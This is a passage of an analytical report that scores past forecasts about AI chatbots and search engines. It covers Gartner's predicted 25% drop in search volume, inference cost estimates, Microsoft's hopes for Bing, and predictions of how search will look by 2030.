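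The marketing agency Seer Interactive came closest to a forecast about citations. In February 2023 it speculated that the results page might come to look "more like a conversation with cited sources", according to the 2026 update of its *Everybody Calm Down. ChatGPT Didn't Kill Google* (2023). AI Overviews fit that description. Oumi found that answers in AI Overviews became more accurate while their citations supported them less often, which nobody quoted here foresaw.

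### Microsoft's hopes for Bing

In a call with investors on 7 February 2023, Microsoft executives said they expected Bing's new chatbot to bring more users, more searches per user and higher advertising prices (*New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call*, 2023). They said people might see fewer ads, but each would be worth more. They expected the gains to come gradually, starting on Windows computers. They didn't say how much market share they expected to gain, or by when.

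Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was bolder in interviews. He said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). He also said he needed only "a few more users", while Google had to keep all its users and its profit margin (Stratechery, *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*).

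Later that year, Nadella testified in the antitrust case against Google and called his earlier mood "exuberance". He spoke of perhaps raising a 3% market share to 3.5%, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). He said that people stayed with Google out of habit, that only a change of default settings would make a difference, and that AI might strengthen Google's position. He had a reason to sound gloomy, because a confident rival would have helped Google's defence.

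Two years later, Bing's share had reached about 4%, slightly above the modest version of Nadella's forecast. Google did "dance" in that it rebuilt its search engine around AI, but it kept its users.

### Would the cost rule out AI answers?

In February 2023, many people thought that AI answers would be ruinously expensive. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, warned of "$30B Of Google Profit Evaporating Overnight". Four days later, Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Peeling The Onion’s Layers*, put the cost at $36 billion a year if ChatGPT, as it then ran, answered every Google search. *The High Cost of Serving LLMs* gives the numbers needed to reproduce the higher figure, 0.36 cents per answer and 320,000 searches a second:

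$0.0036 × 320,000 × 31.5 million seconds in a year ≈ $36 billion

Morgan Stanley's estimate was far lower. The bank calculated that Google's costs could rise by $6 billion by 2024 if a similar AI answered half of Google's searches in 50 words each, according to Inquirer Business (2023) in *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem*. Morgan Stanley put Google's total at 3.3 trillion searches a year, so its estimate also works out at about 0.36 cents per answer. The two estimates differ because they assume different numbers of answers. Patel and Ahmad's figure implies 10 trillion searches a year, about twice the total that Google later announced, so it was much too high even at 2023 prices.

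Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, made the best forecast about cost. He called the extra expense of running a language model "a couple year problem at worst". Twenty months later, Google said it had cut the cost of a query with an AI Overview by more than 90%. Prices for developers fell too. *Who Captures the Value If AI Inference Becomes Cheap?*, by lesbarclays, cites J.P. Morgan figures of $37.50 per million tokens (pieces of words) for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $0.14 for GPT-5 Nano in August 2025. GPT-5 Nano is a very small model, but a small model can be good enough to summarise web pages.

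In 2024, Search Engine Journal still argued that the cost "basically rules out" AI search as a replacement for conventional search, noting that a chatbot subscription cost $20 a month and allowed only 40 questions every three hours. As a forecast for 2026, the claim about cost was wrong. Those terms were for a large, general-purpose model, not for a short answer from a small one, and Google launched AI Overviews across the United States in May 2024.

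### Would habit protect Google?

The argument from habit has done better. Brandsynario, which reported on Buchheit's tweets, argued that people like to open several links when they want different opinions of a film or are choosing a product. This fits the later experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which AI Overviews didn't measurably reduce clicks when people searched to buy something or reach a particular website.

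In 2024, the web-traffic company Datos examined its own data in response to Gartner's forecast. Datos' *Predicted 25% Drop In Search Volume Remains Unclear* reports that Google's share of visits to four websites (Google, Bing, Yahoo and OpenAI) fell only from 91.5% to 90.7% during 2023. Datos correctly concluded that 2026 was much too soon for a 25% drop. It also saw people try OpenAI's chatbot a few times and then stop, and suspected that part of the interest was novelty. But ChatGPT later grew, so the early drop-off was a poor guide to its future use.

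Search Engine Journal made a similar mistake about trust. It cited a Gartner survey in which only 8% of customers had used a chatbot the last time they contacted customer service, and only a quarter of those would use one again. The customer-service bots of 2023 had little in common with ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal's argument that search engines would add AI themselves was much better.

### Gartner's prediction of a 25% fall

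On 19 February 2024, Gartner (2024) published the most quoted forecast on this subject: "By 2026, traditional search engine volume will drop 25%". Gartner also predicted that search marketing would lose market share to "AI chatbots and other virtual agents".

Antin, who made the prediction, explained it in an interview with Kantrowitz (2024), in *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?*. He said people made more than 8 billion searches a day, using another company's figure because Gartner doesn't count searches. He accepted that ChatGPT's 100 million users could not reduce searches by a quarter. But he argued that other companies control how people reach the internet, and that if Apple built an answer service into its 1.5 billion iPhones, people would switch without downloading anything. Kantrowitz asked whether Apple would give up the $18 billion a year that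 Google paid to be the default search engine. Apple later let Siri pass some questions to ChatGPT, but it chose Google's Gemini models for the new versions of Siri.

A quarter of 8 billion searches a day is 2 billion. If ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google, as OpenAI says, it handles roughly 2.7 billion a day. So a substitute of about the size Antin had in mind exists, but Google's searches increased anyway.

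Whether the forecast came true depends on what "volume" means and on whether a Google search with an AI answer still counts as a "traditional" search.

| Meaning of "volume" | If Google searches with AI answers count | If they don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | False | Probably true in the United States |
| Visits to search engines | False, up to the end of 2025 | No usable data |
| Clicks from search engines to websites | Probably false overall, true for some websites | Probably true in the United States |

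Google says its queries are growing faster than at any time in the past five years, so they cannot have fallen by 25% if all of them count. If searches with AI answers are excluded, however, a fall that large seems likely. Nearly every search was conventional before Google launched AI Overviews in 2024. The data company Similarweb found them on 43% of American searches in May 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. If only 57% of searches are still conventional, their number has fallen by at least 25% unless total searches have grown by more than 32% (0.75 / 0.57 ≈ 1.32). Google has not published a total that would settle this, but growth that large in about two years seems unlikely.

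Search engines received a larger share of visits on desktop computers at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Datos figures summarised in Anicca's *The State of Search in 2025*. The average American who used Google made 103 desktop searches in October 2025, down 15% from 121 in October 2024. Datos attributes the fall mainly to unusually heavy searching before the 2024 presidential election.

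Datos found that 44% of desktop Google searches led to a click on another website, down from more than 60% a decade earlier. That is a fall of over a quarter, though total clicks have fallen by less if the number of searches has grown. Much of the fall probably came before AI Overviews, which Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests remove about 16% of all clicks. Some publishers have lost far more than 25% of their clicks.

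Ad clicks don't support the forecast either. Advertisers paid for more clicks in 2026 than in 2025, and in March ChatGPT's advertising revenue was still tiny compared with Google's.

Gartner's announcement supports the reading in the top left of the table. In it, Antin said that AI tools were "replacing user queries that previously may have been executed in traditional search engines". He was therefore talking about queries, and about people taking them elsewhere. Someone who types a question into Google and gets an AI Overview has still used a traditional search engine. On this reading, the forecast was wrong, and the last few weeks of 2026 can't change that.

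AI Mode is a harder case because it works like a chatbot, and MediaPost's *Traditional Search Forecast To Fall 25% By 2026* counted Google's own chatbots among the rivals to traditional search. But AI Mode accounts for only about 7% of searches in Similarweb's data. Even if those searches are excluded, a 25% fall in conventional queries would have required Google's total to fall by about 20%, and the total has grown.

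Gartner's statements since then have been mixed. Gartner (2026) announced in January that AI tools were "far from replacing traditional channels". Only about a third of the 377 American consumers it surveyed thought chatbots were as good as search engines for learning something new. In June, RedUSERS's *Gartner* (2026) described a newer report in which Gartner said AI could become the main way of searching by the end of 2026. That forecast would be close to true only if every Google search with an AI Overview counted as AI search.

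Other forecasts are too vague to score. Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2026, more than a third of web content would be "created for the purposes of" AI search. Nobody can check this without knowing why people wrote each page.

### What the forecasters missed

Forecasters did consider Google's ability to adopt AI. Buchheit named Google or Microsoft, apparently as the companies most likely to build the product he described. He thought the product would be a problem only for Google, because Microsoft depended much less on search. He missed that Google could add AI answers selectively. Google shows Overviews on many searches for information but on few searches to buy or do something, which are worth most to advertisers.

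Most forecasters missed the growth in searching. Antin subtracted from a fixed 8 billion searches a day, and Datos looked at each company's share of visits. Both methods assume that a question put to a chatbot is one taken from Google. Microsoft's executives did expect people to search more, although they hoped for more searches on Bing. On the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive told investors that people were "coming back to Search more" because of its AI features (Pichai, 2026).

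Few people expected chatbots to hurt websites before they hurt search engines. Datos had the evidence in 2024, when it noticed that OpenAI's site sent very few visitors to other websites. It took this as a reason to think chatbots would not gain much ground, since people use search engines to reach other websites. But people also use search engines to get answers, so a service that answers questions without sending visitors on can become popular while websites lose visitors. Rijo reports that in Google's latest results, for the third quarter of 2026, the number of ads it showed on partner websites fell by 14%. This may be another sign that websites are losing visitors, although the drop could have other causes.

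Datos correctly warned that search engines would add so much AI that it might become hard to tell traditional search from AI search. This is why people can still argue about Gartner's forecast.

### Will chatbots replace search engines by 2030?

The main evidence that chatbots will replace search engines comes from the households that have used ChatGPT for longest. They searched about as much as before, or more, in the first months, but much less after five months. If newer users do the same, most of the effect on Google is still to come. OpenAI can also afford to show few ads, and the data that courts and regulators have ordered Google to share could improve its rivals' results.

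However, ChatGPT could match Google's number of searches within a few years. Its weekly users grew by about 60% a year between mid-2025 and September 2026. If its searches grow at that rate too, while Google's grow by 10% a year (an invented figure), the ratio of ChatGPT's searches to Google's would rise by a factor of 1.6 / 1.1, or about 1.45, each year. Starting from one fifth, ChatGPT would match Google in a little over four years, early in 2031. If its searches doubled every year, it would do so in mid-2029. In both cases, Google would be handling more searches than it does today.

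This forecast would look wrong if ChatGPT's searches were still about a fifth of Google's at the end of 2028. Google's search total alone would be a poor test, because follow-up questions in AI Mode can raise it. A better test would be whether long-standing ChatGPT users' conventional searches keep falling or level off.

### Will search engines absorb the technique?

Forrester (2026), in *The SERP Stops Being the Default Between 2028 and 2030*, makes the most precise forecast that is still open. He predicts that between 2028 and 2030, Google will stop showing a ranked list of results as its first response to most queries. He expects this to happen first in the United States, and at least a year later in Britain and the EU. The list would still be one click away. Forrester runs a company that measures how visible brands are in AI answers, so he would benefit from this change.

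His best argument is that Google has already built everything it needs. Since May 2024, Google has had a "Web" filter that shows only links, and it could move the old results page behind that button at any time. He thinks Google is waiting because the old page has the most proven ads. In mid-2026, a test version of Chrome briefly sent searches from the address bar straight to AI Mode. A Google vice president called this an error and said the company had no plans to make AI Mode the default for Chrome searches.

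Forrester also points out that AI Mode had a billion monthly users but handled only 0.34% of Google searches from January to April 2026. Similarweb's October figure is about twenty times as high. The two figures may have been measured differently, but Google also redesigned its search box in between.

A second forecast is about visits to websites rather than Google losing users. Gartner's *AI in Marketing* (2024) estimates that by 2028, many brands will lose at least half of their visits from organic search. Search Engine Land quotes a stronger version without the words "many brands", and says Gartner based it partly on a survey of 299 consumers.

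AI Overviews alone probably won't halve the average website's visits from search. They cut clicks by about 40% on the searches where they appear, so the loss would be about 40% even if they appeared on every search. AI Mode could halve visits, because only about 2% of its queries send a visitor to another website, compared with about 18% of ordinary searches, according to the Similarweb data that Forrester cites. At those rates, visits would halve if about 56% of searches moved to AI Mode. Some AI Mode queries are follow-up questions, so the real effect of moving a search is probably smaller. If Forrester is right about Google's default, Gartner's forecast could also come true, perhaps a year or two late.

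Money is the most likely obstacle to his forecast. Forrester estimates that exchange rates explain only one or two of the five percentage points by which Google's search growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and AI Mode's lower earnings are among the other causes. It would count strongly against his forecast if AI Mode still earned much less per query in 2028 and Google responded by sending fewer people to it. It would also count strongly against it if most American searches still opened with a ranked list at the end of 2030.

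### Will people keep using both?

People already use chatbots and search engines for different things. Datos found that Google was the site people most often visited after using an AI tool, and that ChatGPT was the seventh most common destination after a search. Datos' president, Eli Goodman, thinks people use AI to learn about a subject and Google to act on what they have learned or to find sources (quoted in Anicca's summary). In Gartner's surveys, 18% of consumers used an AI tool to help write a Google query. *Why Users Are Fleeing To AI-Free Search* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 57% of people prefer traditional search for important topics.

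Surveys of preferences are weak evidence about the future, because people often say they prefer what they are used to. People also seem to search less after several months of using a chatbot, so any division of labour between search engines and chatbots is still shifting towards chatbots. The division would be stable if the decline in searching stopped once people had moved their requests for explanations to chatbots, and they kept using Google for shops, local businesses and particular websites. This forecast would look doubtful if experienced users also began to shop and find websites through a chatbot without returning to Google.

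It is compatible with Forrester's forecast, though, because Google could make AI Mode its default while hundreds of millions of people kept using ChatGPT. Of the three outcomes, replacement by 2030 has the least support, because it would require ChatGPT to grow faster than it has recently and Google to start shrinking.
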